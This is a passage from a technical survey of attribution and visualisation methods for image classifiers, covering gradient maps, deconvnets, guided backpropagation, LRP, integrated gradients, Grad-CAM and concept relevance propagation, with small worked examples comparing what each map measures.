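M(i, j) = max over colours of |w(i, j, colour)|

A bright point may mark a pixel that raises the score or one that lowers it, because the absolute value removes the difference.

Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects. They took colours from the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest values as examples of the object, and from the lowest 30 per cent as examples of the background. A standard segmentation program then extended the two regions by colour, and they drew the box around the largest connected object region. A threshold on the map would not have been enough, because the map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, such as the face of a dog.

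In the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, this procedure had a top-5 error of 46.4 per cent, the share of images for which none of its five guesses combined the right label with an accurate box. The winner's error was 29.9 per cent, but its training used object locations, whereas Simonyan and colleagues trained their network only on labels. Their fully supervised entry from the previous year did worse, with an error of 50.0 per cent on the same dataset.

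The result is good evidence that the gradient contains information about where objects are, but weaker evidence that the map explains the label, partly because the colour segmentation helped locate the objects. A box around the object is also the wrong standard when the network uses the background. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues' map for a cabbage butterfly on a leaf also highlighted the leaf. A test based on boxes would count this as an error even if the leaf had contributed to the label.

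### The deconvolutional network

Zeiler and Fergus visualised hidden channels with a deconvolutional network, or *deconvnet*, which uses the trained classifier's own components in reverse and needs no training of its own. The method is meant to show which pattern in the image caused one particular hidden activation.

1. Pass the photograph through the classifier and record every activation. At each max-pooling step, also record which position in each neighbourhood had the largest value. Zeiler and Fergus call these records *switches*.
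2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool. Max-pooling cannot be reversed exactly because it discards all values but the largest. The deconvnet puts the value back where the switch says the maximum was and fills the other positions with zeros. If a neighbourhood contained 1, 5, 2 and 0, for example, the returning value goes to the second position.
4. Rectify. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the deconvnet applies a ReLU to the returning signal as well.
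5. Filter. Apply the same filters as in the classifier, flipped vertically and horizontally, to get a reconstruction of the layer below.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the signal reaches the pixels.

The switches put each part of the reconstruction where the corresponding part of the photograph was, so the reconstruction resembles a small piece of the original, with structures weighted by how much they contributed to the activation. Zeiler and Fergus stress that these reconstructions are "not samples from the model", since no generative process produced them. A dog's nose in the reconstruction comes from the dog in the photograph, so it doesn't show the network's general representation of a nose.

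Zeiler and Fergus checked these pictures by occlusion. When the grey square covered the region that appeared in a channel's picture, the channel's activity dropped strongly. They took this as confirmation that the picture showed the structure that stimulated the channel. They tested only a few examples, and the results support the location more than the fine detail, because covering a whole face cannot show which lines in it mattered.

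In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) were more explicit about the limits of the method. They wrote that the switches make the reconstruction depend on an image, so it does not directly show learned features. Their own classifier had no max-pooling and needed no switches, so they could run the deconvnet without an image. This produced clear patterns for the first three layers but no sharp, recognisable structure for higher layers.

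They attribute the failure to the higher layers' tolerance of variation. One picture can represent a low-layer unit because it responds to more or less one pattern, but a high-layer unit responds to many different images that no single image can represent, so a reasonable reconstruction has to start from a particular input. This is a good argument for image-specific visualisation, but it does not rule out class-general visualisation, since a set of generated images can show different facets of a unit.

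### Three ways back through a ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues showed that the deconvnet and the input gradient are almost the same calculation. Both send a signal back through the flipped filters, and at a max-pooling step both pass it only to the position of the maximum. They differ only at the ReLU, where the gradient passes the signal back if the ReLU's input was positive when the photograph went through the network, while the deconvnet passes it back if the returning signal itself is positive.

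Springenberg and colleagues combined both conditions in *guided backpropagation*. If x is the ReLU's input on the way forward and R is the signal that arrives on the way back, the rules are:

| | Signal passed back | x > 0, R > 0 | x < 0, R > 0 | x > 0, R < 0 | x < 0, R < 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | R if x > 0, otherwise 0 | passes | blocked | passes | blocked |
| Deconvolution | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 | passes | passes | blocked | blocked |
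| Guided backpropagation | R if x > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 | passes | blocked | blocked | blocked |

Only the first rule gives a true derivative. The deconvnet can send a signal back through a ReLU that was off, even though a slight change to that ReLU's input would not have changed the response. Guided backpropagation avoids this problem but blocks negative signals, which correspond to neurons that reduced the chosen activation. Its picture therefore shows which pixels raised that activation along the remaining paths, and leaves out much of what lowered it.

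People use guided backpropagation because its pictures are sharper. Springenberg and colleagues compared the methods by adding max-pooling to their network after training, so that the deconvnet would have switches. Guided backpropagation produced clear images with or without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them. Adding max-pooling late might have put the deconvnet at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on a network trained with max-pooling. The images from guided backpropagation still looked cleaner.

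However, a clean picture may not be an accurate explanation. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) used a photograph of a cat and a dog and found that guided backpropagation gave nearly identical pictures for "tiger cat" and "boxer", each showing the fine details of both animals. Such a picture does little to explain why the network chose one label over the other. A separate test is needed to check whether the picture depends on the trained weights at all.

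### Sensitivity and contribution

Even the true gradient measures only sensitivity, so it does not answer the question that Montavon and colleagues consider more basic, "what makes this image a car?"

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, illustrate the difference with a photograph of a scooter. Parts of the empty street had high sensitivity, although an empty street is weak evidence for a scooter. They explain that adding motorbike-like structures there would raise the score. The gradient correctly reflects this effect, but an image with those structures added is not the one the network classified.

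The same thing happens in a linear classifier, f(x) = Σ x_p w_p. Suppose x_p records how strongly a wheel-like shape is present at position p, and its weight w_p is 3. If no such shape is there, x_p = 0. The sensitivity in Montavon and colleagues' version is still w_p² = 9, but the contribution to the score is x_p w_p = 0.

Conversely, a gradient map can miss an input that matters. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function with one input, f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give the input no importance, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1 rather than 0. A deep network can behave the same way when it has more than enough evidence for a class. Slightly changing any one pixel then has no effect on the output, even though the pixels together produced it.

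The simplest way to measure contribution in a deep network is *gradient times input*:

R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

Montavon and colleagues derive gradient × input from a Taylor expansion around a point x̃ where f(x̃) = 0, which gives each pixel the share (x_i − x̃_i) · ∂f/∂x_i. In a ReLU network without constant terms, halving every pixel value halves the output, and shrinking the image almost to zero turns no ReLU on or off. The gradient therefore stays the same, the higher-order terms vanish, and the shares add up exactly to f(x). A pixel gets a large share if it has a large value and the output is sensitive to it.

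This method shows how the score divides among the pixels, compared with an input of zeros. Zero means black in some networks and the average training colour in others, so the map can depend on image preprocessing. A pixel with a value of zero always gets a share of zero, even if its darkness helped to identify the object. Most real networks also have constant terms, so the shares may not add up to the score.

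Montavon and colleagues also object that the explanation can jump when the prediction hardly changes. For f(x) = max(x₁, x₂), the whole output is attributed to whichever input is larger, even if only slightly. They saw similar jumps in a digit classifier as they moved a handwritten "2" from left to right. The output varied fairly little, but the shares that gradient times input gave to the four quarters of the image changed sharply, as did the sensitivities.

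### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, divides the score one layer at a time instead of all at once. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to its own value, f(x). Each neuron then passes its relevance to its inputs in the layer below, until all of it has reached the pixels. The main condition is that no relevance may appear or disappear on the way:

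f(x) = … = Σ_k R_k = Σ_j R_j = … = Σ_i R_i

Here k indexes the neurons of one layer, j those of the layer below, and i the pixels. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out.

In the basic rule, an input's share is proportional to what it contributed when the network classified the image. If neuron j has the activation a_j and w_jk is the weight of its connection to neuron k, then

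R_(j←k) = R_k · a_j w_jk / Σ_i a_i w_ik

where i now runs over all the inputs of neuron k. The relevance of neuron j is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons above it. LRP thus answers the question of how the score divides among the pixels if every neuron shares out its relevance by this rule.

Bach and colleagues note that the conservation condition neither determines a unique map nor guarantees a meaningful one. They give a rule that satisfies the condition but makes every share positive whenever the prediction is positive, so no pixel can count as evidence against the label. The basic rule keeps the signs, but it can produce huge values when positive and negative contributions almost cancel, because the denominator is then close to zero.

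The *αβ-rule* avoids this by treating positive and negative contributions separately:

R_j = Σ_k [α · a_j w_jk⁺ / Σ_i a_i w_ik⁺ − β · a_j w_jk⁻ / Σ_i a_i w_ik⁻] · R_k

The signs ⁺ and ⁻ select the positive and negative weights, and α − β = 1, so that relevance is conserved. The effect of the choice is easy to see for a single neuron with a relevance of 6 and three inputs, which contributed 6, 3 and −3:

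| Rule | Share of the input that contributed 6 | Share of the input that contributed 3 | Share of the input that contributed −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to size, ignoring signs | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Basic rule | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| αβ-rule with α = 1, β = 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| αβ-rule with α = 2, β = 1 | 8 | 4 | −6 |

Every row adds up to 6, yet the third input can appear as support, as irrelevant or as strong counter-evidence. Conservation therefore helps to check the arithmetic, but what a blue or red pixel means depends on the rule.

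Montavon and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the version with α = 1 and β = 0. In a ReLU network whose constant terms are zero or negative, it is equivalent to a separate Taylor expansion at each neuron, around a nearby point where that neuron's relevance is zero. This version also avoided the sudden jumps in the test with the moving digit. They choose α and β partly by results, and found that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on one older network, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet.

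LRP can also use different rules in different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies LRP to classifiers of tissue images, using the αβ-rule in the convolutional layers and the *ε-rule* in the final layer. The ε-rule is the basic rule with a small number added to the denominator to keep it away from zero. The maps show evidence for a class in red and evidence against it in blue.

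The evidence for LRP comes largely from *pixel-flipping*, a test that removes the regions with the highest relevance first and records how fast the score falls, on the assumption that a better map leads to a faster fall. Samek and colleagues report that the score fell faster with LRP than with sensitivity analysis on ImageNet photographs, and Montavon and colleagues found the same for handwritten digits when they blacked out patches of 4 by 4 pixels. These results favour LRP for ranking the regions of an existing image, though Sundararajan and colleagues' objection to unnatural images also applies here. The test also puts sensitivity analysis at a disadvantage, because it makes large changes to the image and sensitivity analysis measures the effect of slight ones.

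Shares that add up are useful in practice because one can sum them over a region. Samek and colleagues compared the relevance inside and outside the boxes around objects for the 20 categories of PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Most of the relevance for "airplane" and "sheep" lay inside the box, but the surroundings contributed a much larger share for "chair" and "sofa". One might have inferred from preferred inputs that the network associates chairs with rooms, but one could not have used them to measure how much the rooms contributed to the response in actual photographs.

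### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP because its map can depend on how the network carries out a calculation. They construct two small networks that give the same output for every input but get different maps from LRP. This difference seems hard to justify if an explanation is supposed to assign credit for the output, but someone who wants to know how this particular network arrived at its answer might not mind it.

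Their alternative, *integrated gradients*, uses only ordinary gradients, which are the same for any two networks that compute the same function. It compares the image x with a *baseline* x′, an input that stands for the absence of evidence and is usually a black image. The method brightens the baseline gradually into the image and adds up the gradients along the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα, for α from 0 to 1

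A program approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5 per cent of the exact result.

The values add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*. If the computed sum is not close to this difference, users need more steps. Integrated gradients therefore answers the question of how the difference between the outputs for this image and the baseline divides among the pixels.

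The method solves the flat-function problem above. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in the output.

There is also a mathematical argument for the formula. Suppose a method must give the same result for equivalent networks, give nothing to an input that never affects the output, explain a weighted sum of two networks by the same weighted sum of their explanations, and satisfy completeness. Only methods that add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the image always meet these conditions. Of these paths, only the straight one also treats interchangeable inputs equally.

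If one allows averages over several paths, other methods also meet these conditions, including one based on the Shapley value from economics. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley method attributes half to each input, because raising either one alone would leave the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

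The choice of baseline affects the result more directly. The formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, so a black pixel in the photograph gets exactly zero with a black baseline. A black dog's fur would seem irrelevant for this reason alone. An image of random noise could also represent the absence of an object, though Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. They recommend a baseline whose score is near zero, but warn that this is not enough, because an adversarial image can have a near-zero score and still contain patterns that would show up in the map.

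The method was also applied to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. For one photograph, the values were concentrated on a few spots that appeared to be lesions. The edges of these spots had positive values and their interiors negative ones, which suggested that the network was responding to the boundary. A specialist could use such a map to check a borderline grade, but could not do so with a picture of a typical diseased retina.

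### Grad-CAM

The methods above give a value to every pixel. Grad-CAM gives values to regions instead, by stopping the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because its channels respond to complex features such as parts of objects, but it still keeps their positions in the image. For each channel k, they average the gradient of the class score y_c over all Z positions in the channel's grid:

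α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_(i,j) ∂y_c / ∂A_k(i, j)

Here A_k(i, j) is the channel's activation at position (i, j), and α_k measures how much the channel supports the class. The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero:

L_c = relu(Σ_k α_k A_k)

A region is bright in a Grad-CAM map if it strongly activates channels that raise the score for class c, so the map shows which regions contained features that supported this class. Grad-CAM uses both the activations and the gradient, so it is closer to gradient times input than to a plain gradient map, although its values don't add up to the score because of the averaging and the ReLU.

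Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU to keep only features with a positive influence. Regions with negative values probably belong to other categories in the image. Without the ReLU, the maps sometimes covered more than the chosen class and were worse at locating objects. Reversing the gradient's sign makes the same procedure mark regions that count against the class. In the photograph with the cat and the dog, each animal's map covered only that animal.

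The drawback is low resolution. The last convolutional layer in VGG has a 14 by 14 grid, so enlarging the map to the size of the photograph gives a soft blob. It may show that the cat mattered but not whether its stripes or its ears did. *Guided Grad-CAM* adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map by the picture from guided backpropagation. The result shows stripes on the cat and leaves out the dog, but the fine lines still come from a method that hardly distinguishes the two classes.

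On the VGG-16 network, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM had a top-5 localisation error of 46.41 per cent, compared with 51.46 per cent for gradient maps. The first figure is almost the same as Simonyan and colleagues' result, but they used a different network and test set. Selvaraju and colleagues also compared several kinds of map with occlusion on 2510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the network, but 0.254 is still low, and someone who used Grad-CAM and occlusion on the same image could easily get different answers.

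In another experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The Grad-CAM maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat, although the network now gave both classes a probability of practically zero. The researchers present this as evidence that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial changes. It also means that a sensible-looking map for a class does not show that the network gives that class a high probability, and these two maps do not explain the label "airliner".

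Selvaraju and colleagues' most useful example is a classifier they trained to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. It did well on other pictures from the search but reached only 82 per cent accuracy on a more balanced test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the training pictures 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. When they retrained the classifier with more male nurses and female doctors, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy rose to 90 per cent. The maps suggested that the network was using gender, and the retraining supported this, but the maps alone did not prove it because a face has many other properties.

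### Vision transformers in 2025 and 2026

These methods were all designed for convolutional networks, and some suit the vision transformers of 2025 and 2026 better than others. Occlusion needs only the output, and gradient maps, gradient times input and integrated gradients need only an ordinary gradient, so all four work on a transformer without changes. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation suit transformers poorly because their special rules are for ReLUs and max-pooling. A standard vision transformer has no max-pooling and uses a smoother function in place of the ReLU.

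Grad-CAM needs a grid of activations. A transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of numbers for each, so arranging these lists in the order of the patches gives a grid. The formula then works as before, but a bright square is less reliable evidence about the pixels under it because the transformer mixes information across positions, as *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* warned.

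LRP needs more adaptation because the rules above share out relevance along connections with fixed weights. A transformer layer updates each patch by mixing in information from the others, in proportions called *attention weights* that it calculates afresh for each image. The layer therefore multiplies one set of activations by another, so LRP needs an additional rule for dividing relevance between them, and researchers have proposed several.

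Another method displays the attention weights themselves as a map, which is quick and requires no gradient. But the weights show only how patches exchanged information, and they are the same for every class. Sundararajan and colleagues had already warned against using attention as an explanation in text networks, because an input can also influence the output by other routes. The same is true of vision transformers, where much of the information about a patch bypasses the attention step.

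## Both questions put to a network small enough to check by hand

When two visualisations of a real classifier disagree, it is hard to tell whether one is wrong or they answer different questions. This is easier with a three-pixel image and a one-line formula for the score, because anyone can work out what each change to the image would do. The networks below are invented examples in which a pixel value of zero means that nothing is there.

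### A weighted sum

Suppose the class score is

S = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃

We find the preferred input by maximising S − λ‖x‖² with λ = 0.5. For pixel 1 this means maximising 3x₁ − 0.5x₁², which peaks at x₁ = 3. Doing the same for the other two pixels gives (3, −2, 1), which is the list of weights. With λ = 0.25 the answer would be (6, −4, 2), so only the proportions between the pixel values reflect the network, and λ sets their overall size.

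The gradient map shows the size of each weight, (3, 2, 1), and is the same for every image. Although people use this method to explain single images, here it produces a class-general picture. That picture contains less information than the preferred input because it omits the signs, which show that pixel 2 counts against the class.

Gradient times input does depend on the image:

| Image | Score | Gradient map | Gradient times input |
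|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 2) | 5 | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 0, 2) |
| (0, 1, 4) | 2 | (3, 2, 1) | (0, −2, 4) |

Pixel 3 has the smallest weight, but in the second image it is the only pixel that supports the class. The shares add up to the score, and each share equals the amount the score would drop if that pixel were set to zero.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point with an investment example. Two investments, x₁ and x₂, grow into a capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ after ten years. Somebody with a little more to invest should choose the second, which returns almost ten times as much per dollar. But if the investments were $100,000 and $1,000, the first produced $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. The rates of return correspond to the gradient, and the amounts produced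 correspond to gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues call these "local" and "global" attribution, but both can describe a single case, so "global" here does not mean class-general.

The shares depend on which pixel values count as absence. Pixel 2 gets no share for the image (1, 0, 2) because its value is zero. If we compare the image with (1, 1, 1) instead, the shares become (0, 2, 1), and pixel 2 gets the largest share because it is dark.

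### Two routes to one class

Now let the pixels range from 0 to 1, and let the score be

S = max(2(x₁ + x₂), 3x₃)

A network could recognise a "bicycle" class either by two wheels (pixels 1 and 2) or by the handlebars (pixel 3). It can calculate this with a single ReLU, as 3x₃ + relu(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3x₃).

With a penalty of 0.1‖x‖², the preferred input is (1, 1, 0), which has a score of 4 and a penalty of 0.2. Handlebars alone, (0, 0, 1), have a score of 3 and a penalty of 0.1. Pixel 3 is blank in the preferred input only because of the penalty, since adding the handlebars to the wheels leaves the score at 4. A blank area in a preferred input is therefore not evidence that the network ignores that area.

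Gradient ascent would not always find this image. If the handlebars are ahead at the starting point, each step strengthens them and the penalty fades the wheels, so the search ends at (0, 0, 1). With starting points chosen uniformly at random, this happens about 35 per cent of the time. A single search would reveal only one facet of the class, but several would probably reveal both.

The image (0.2, 0.1, 1) scores 3, entirely through the handlebars, and gradient times input gives (0, 0, 3). Explaining this score with the preferred input would wrongly attribute it to the wheels. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows that this mismatch can be made much worse on purpose, using a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose generated images show a donut.

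The image (1, 1, 1) has both wheels and handlebars, and its score is 4. Gradient times input gives (2, 2, 0). Yet removing one wheel lowers the score by only 1, because the handlebars then determine the score, which is 3. Removing both wheels also lowers it by only 1. The next table compares the actual drop in score when pixels are removed with the drop predicted by adding up the values in each map.

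| Pixels removed | Score left | Actual cost | Predicted from gradient times input | Predicted from removing pixels one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Neither map correctly predicts the effect of every removal, and no other choice of three numbers would. A map that predicts single removals correctly must give pixels 1 and 2 a value of 1 each. These values add up to 2, but removing both pixels lowers the output by only 1. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this result for gradient times input, integrated gradients, one-pixel occlusion and two related methods. None of them can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible set of pixels unless the model behaves linearly.

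### Which "what if" each number answers

The two maps differ because they measure the effects of different changes to the image. Ancona and colleagues show that removing a pixel lowers the score by the pixel's value multiplied by the average gradient as that pixel alone rises from zero to that value. In the image (1, 1, 1), raising pixel 1 from zero has no effect until it reaches 0.5, where the wheels match the handlebars. From there to 1 the gradient is 2. The average gradient is therefore 1, and since the pixel's value is also 1, removing the wheel lowers the score by 1.

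Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the image itself, which is 2. It shows what would happen if the whole image faded slightly. At 99 per cent brightness the score is 3.96, and each wheel accounts for 0.02 of the drop. The wheels stay ahead of the handlebars at any brightness, so integrated gradients with a black baseline also give (2, 2, 0).

The Shapley method gives a third answer. It starts from a blank image, adds the pixels one by one in every possible order, and averages how much each pixel raises the score when added. All three pixels get 4/3. Pixel 3 adds nothing once both wheels are present, but it gets as much as a wheel because it adds 3 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second.

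All of these numbers are correct. Gradient times input shows which features produced the score of 4, and it attributes the whole score to the wheels. Removing a particular wheel shows whether the network needed it. Removing one pixel at a time does not show that the handlebars are a backup, because removing them from the complete image does not change the score.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, generalise this idea. They show that eight common methods all approximate the network by a linear function, but over different sets of altered images. The plain gradient approximates it over images with a tiny amount of random noise, gradient times input over slightly faded copies, integrated gradients over copies at every brightness down to black, and occlusion over images with single pixels switched off. They also prove that, if the network is not linear,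 an explanation that is accurate for one set must be inaccurate for some other set. Asking for the best map therefore makes little sense without saying which changes it should predict. Their framework does not cover Grad-CAM, the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, so it is harder to say what change those maps describe.

Gradient times input jumps where the two routes tie, as it does for max(x₁, x₂). Lowering pixel 1 from 0.76 to 0.74 in the image (0.76, 0.75, 1) changes the shares from (1.52, 1.5, 0) to (0, 0, 3). SmoothGrad softens such jumps by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. At the tie, (0.75, 0.75, 1), half the copies have the gradient (2, 2, 0) and half have (0, 0, 3), so the average is (1, 1, 1.5). But according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), this average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, so the smoother map describes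 a slightly different network.

### Holding the preferred input near an image

The localisation term is Montavon and colleagues' penalty for differing from a chosen image x₀. For the weighted sum, with no other penalty, the search maximises

S(x) − η‖x − x₀‖²

where η sets how tightly the term holds the result to x₀. The solution is x* = x₀ + w/(2η), where w is the list of weights, (3, −2, 1). Starting from the image (1, 0, 2), we get:

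| η | Preferred input near x₀ | Change from x₀ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (4, −2, 3) | (3, −2, 1) | 19 |
| 50 | (1.03, −0.02, 2.01) | (0.03, −0.02, 0.01) | 5.14 |

If x₀ is a blank image and η is 0.5, the formula gives the ordinary preferred input from the first example. As η grows, the result approaches x₀ and becomes less informative, as Montavon and colleagues warned.

However, the change from x₀ keeps its direction as it gets smaller, and multiplying it by 2η gives the input gradient, (3, −2, 1), in both rows. We can therefore recover the gradient map, with its signs, by subtracting x₀ from the result and enlarging the difference.

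If activation maximisation started from a photograph instead of random pixels, its first step would be the gradient at that photograph multiplied by the step size. The gradient map shows the size of this first step at each pixel, while a preferred input is the result of many steps. Simonyan and colleagues could therefore produce both of their visualisations with the same calculation.

Like any measure of sensitivity, though, the first step does not show what produced the existing score. For the image (1, 0, 2), the step makes pixel 2 negative, but that pixel contributed nothing to the score of 5.

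### What carries over to deep networks

A deep ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions, and within each region its output is a linear function of the pixels (*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, 2024). Much of the first example therefore applies within each region. The bicycle network has two regions, one for each route.

If the network also has no constant terms, gradient times input adds up to the score, as Montavon and colleagues showed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that this happens only when the function is linear, but the bicycle score is not linear and its shares (2, 2, 0) still add up to the score of 4.

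The two questions also remain connected, but only close to the image. For any network with a gradient at x₀, a large η keeps the preferred input close to x₀, and the two differ in the direction of that gradient. With a smaller η, the direction can change completely. For the bicycle network and the image (0.2, 0.1, 0.5), the preferred input with η = 50 is (0.2, 0.1, 0.53), which has slightly stronger handlebars. With η = 0.5, it is (1, 1, 0.5), which has two full wheels and the original handlebars. These two results change entirely different pixels, whereas in the weighted sum they differed only in the size of the change.

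The size of the regions determines how close is close enough, and they can be very small. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, found that before training, the average distance from an input to the nearest boundary is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. Crossing a boundary in the bicycle network replaces the whole gradient. In a large network, it switches one ReLU among many, so the gradient probably changes much less, but covering half of a photograph could cross a great many boundaries.

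A gradient can also be misleading when the score is almost exactly a weighted sum. Adding 0.001 · sin(10,000x₁) to the first example never changes the score by more than 0.001, but at x₁ = 1 it moves the gradient for pixel 1 from 3 to about −6.5. This more than doubles the pixel's apparent importance in the gradient map and gives it the wrong sign for any change large enough to see. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) uses functions with such tiny wiggles to make a general argument. The paper calls an explanation informative if it narrows down, in a precise mathematical sense, which functions are possible. The score and gradient at one point fully determine a linear function, but the gradient is not informative when the function could be any differentiable one.

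This result concerns what we can infer when we know almost nothing else about the function, but trained classifiers may be smoother than an arbitrary function. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative again if the function's gradients and curvature are small enough. They also note that classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes often have interpretable gradients, which fits their theory. However, they developed the theory for tabular data and leave images to future research.

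The maps also disagree on a larger network. Ancona and colleagues compared one-pixel removal with integrated gradients on a classifier of handwritten digits by deleting the pixels that each method ranked highest. At first, the score changed faster when they followed the ranking from one-pixel removal. After about 20 pixels, it changed more with the ranking from integrated gradients, which seemed better at finding pixels that mattered together. All the methods agreed on a very shallow network that judged whether film reviews were positive, because that network behaved almost like a weighted sum.

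Montavon and colleagues' localisation term works poorly for making pictures with deep networks, partly because photographs have so many pixels. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a small colour photograph, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each number by 0.01 in the right direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, would hardly be visible but would raise the score by about 15. A search that has to stay close to the photograph can therefore raise the score a lot without drawing anything. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) reports this problem with a trained classifier, where a penalty on pixel distance produced only faint patterns spread across the image. Without a penalty, unrelated objects appeared all over it. Penalising the distance between the original and altered images' activations in an early layer worked better, and strengthened details already in the photograph.

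## Combining the two: what the network detected and where

One way to connect the two questions is to strengthen details already in a photograph. Other researchers keep the two kinds of picture separate but use them together, on the view that explaining a single decision takes both. An attribution map shows where the evidence for a label was, but not what the network detected there. That information comes from a preferred input, which shows what a unit responds to but does not by itself show whether the unit mattered for this photograph.

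Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, illustrate the problem with a classifier that estimates people's ages. The attribution maps for three people of very different ages all highlighted the eyes, which doesn't explain why the estimates differed. Looking at what the relevant units respond to suggested that the estimates differed because the network had detected large irises and round eyes in the child, more visible white of the eye in the young adult, and heavy wrinkles in the person over 60.

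### Pictures for positions and channels

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, combined the two kinds of picture for GoogLeNet. A hidden layer's activations form a block of numbers, with two dimensions for the position in the image and one for the channel. Each position has hundreds of activations, which a person can't interpret from the numbers alone. The researchers therefore generated a preferred input for every channel and listed the channels active at a position in order of strength, each with its picture. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, the list might begin with pictures of a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur.

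"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" uses pictures rather than words to show what each channel detects, because words lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several channels for floppy ears, and these channels seem to respond to different ear lengths, degrees of droopiness and surroundings.

A single picture can also represent the combination of channels active at one position. Doing this for every position turns the photograph into a grid of generated pictures, each sized by how strongly the network responded there. Grids for successive layers show edges first and parts of objects later.

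The grid shows what the network detected, but a network can detect something without using it for the label. To find out what supported the label, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues estimate the contribution of channel k at position (i, j) to the score of class c:

contribution = a_k(i, j) · ∂S_c / ∂a_k(i, j)

This method applies gradient times input to a hidden layer instead of the pixels. Adding up the contributions of all channels at one position shows how much that position mattered, and adding up one channel's contributions over all positions shows how much that channel mattered. The second sum can show, for example, how much the floppy-ear channel raised the "Labrador retriever" score.

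Either sum loses information, as an invented example with two channels and two positions shows:

| | Photograph A, left | Photograph A, right | Photograph B, left | Photograph B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear channel | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Snout channel | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In both photographs, the ear channel contributes 4 and the snout channel 2, while the left side contributes 4 and the right side 2. These totals don't show that the evidence for ears is on both sides of photograph B but only on the left of photograph A. Showing every number would reveal this difference, but a real layer has tens of thousands of them.

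As a compromise, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues use matrix factorisation to approximate the block with a few groups, each combining certain channels with certain positions. The groups can describe either the activations, which show what the network detected, or the contributions, which show what caused its answer. Each photograph requires its own groups.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* demonstrates its displays, which it calls speculative, but does not test them. It uses GoogLeNet because that network's neurons seem unusually meaningful.

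### Passing relevance through one channel

Concept relevance propagation, or CRP, divides an attribution map into separate maps for separate channels. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network in shares. CRP does the same until it reaches the layer of interest. There it keeps the relevance of one chosen channel, sets that of all the others to zero, and continues to the pixels. In that layer the rule becomes

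R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · δ_j · R_j

where z_ij is what neuron i contributed to neuron j, z_j is the sum of all such contributions, and δ_j is 1 for neurons in the chosen channel and 0 for the rest.

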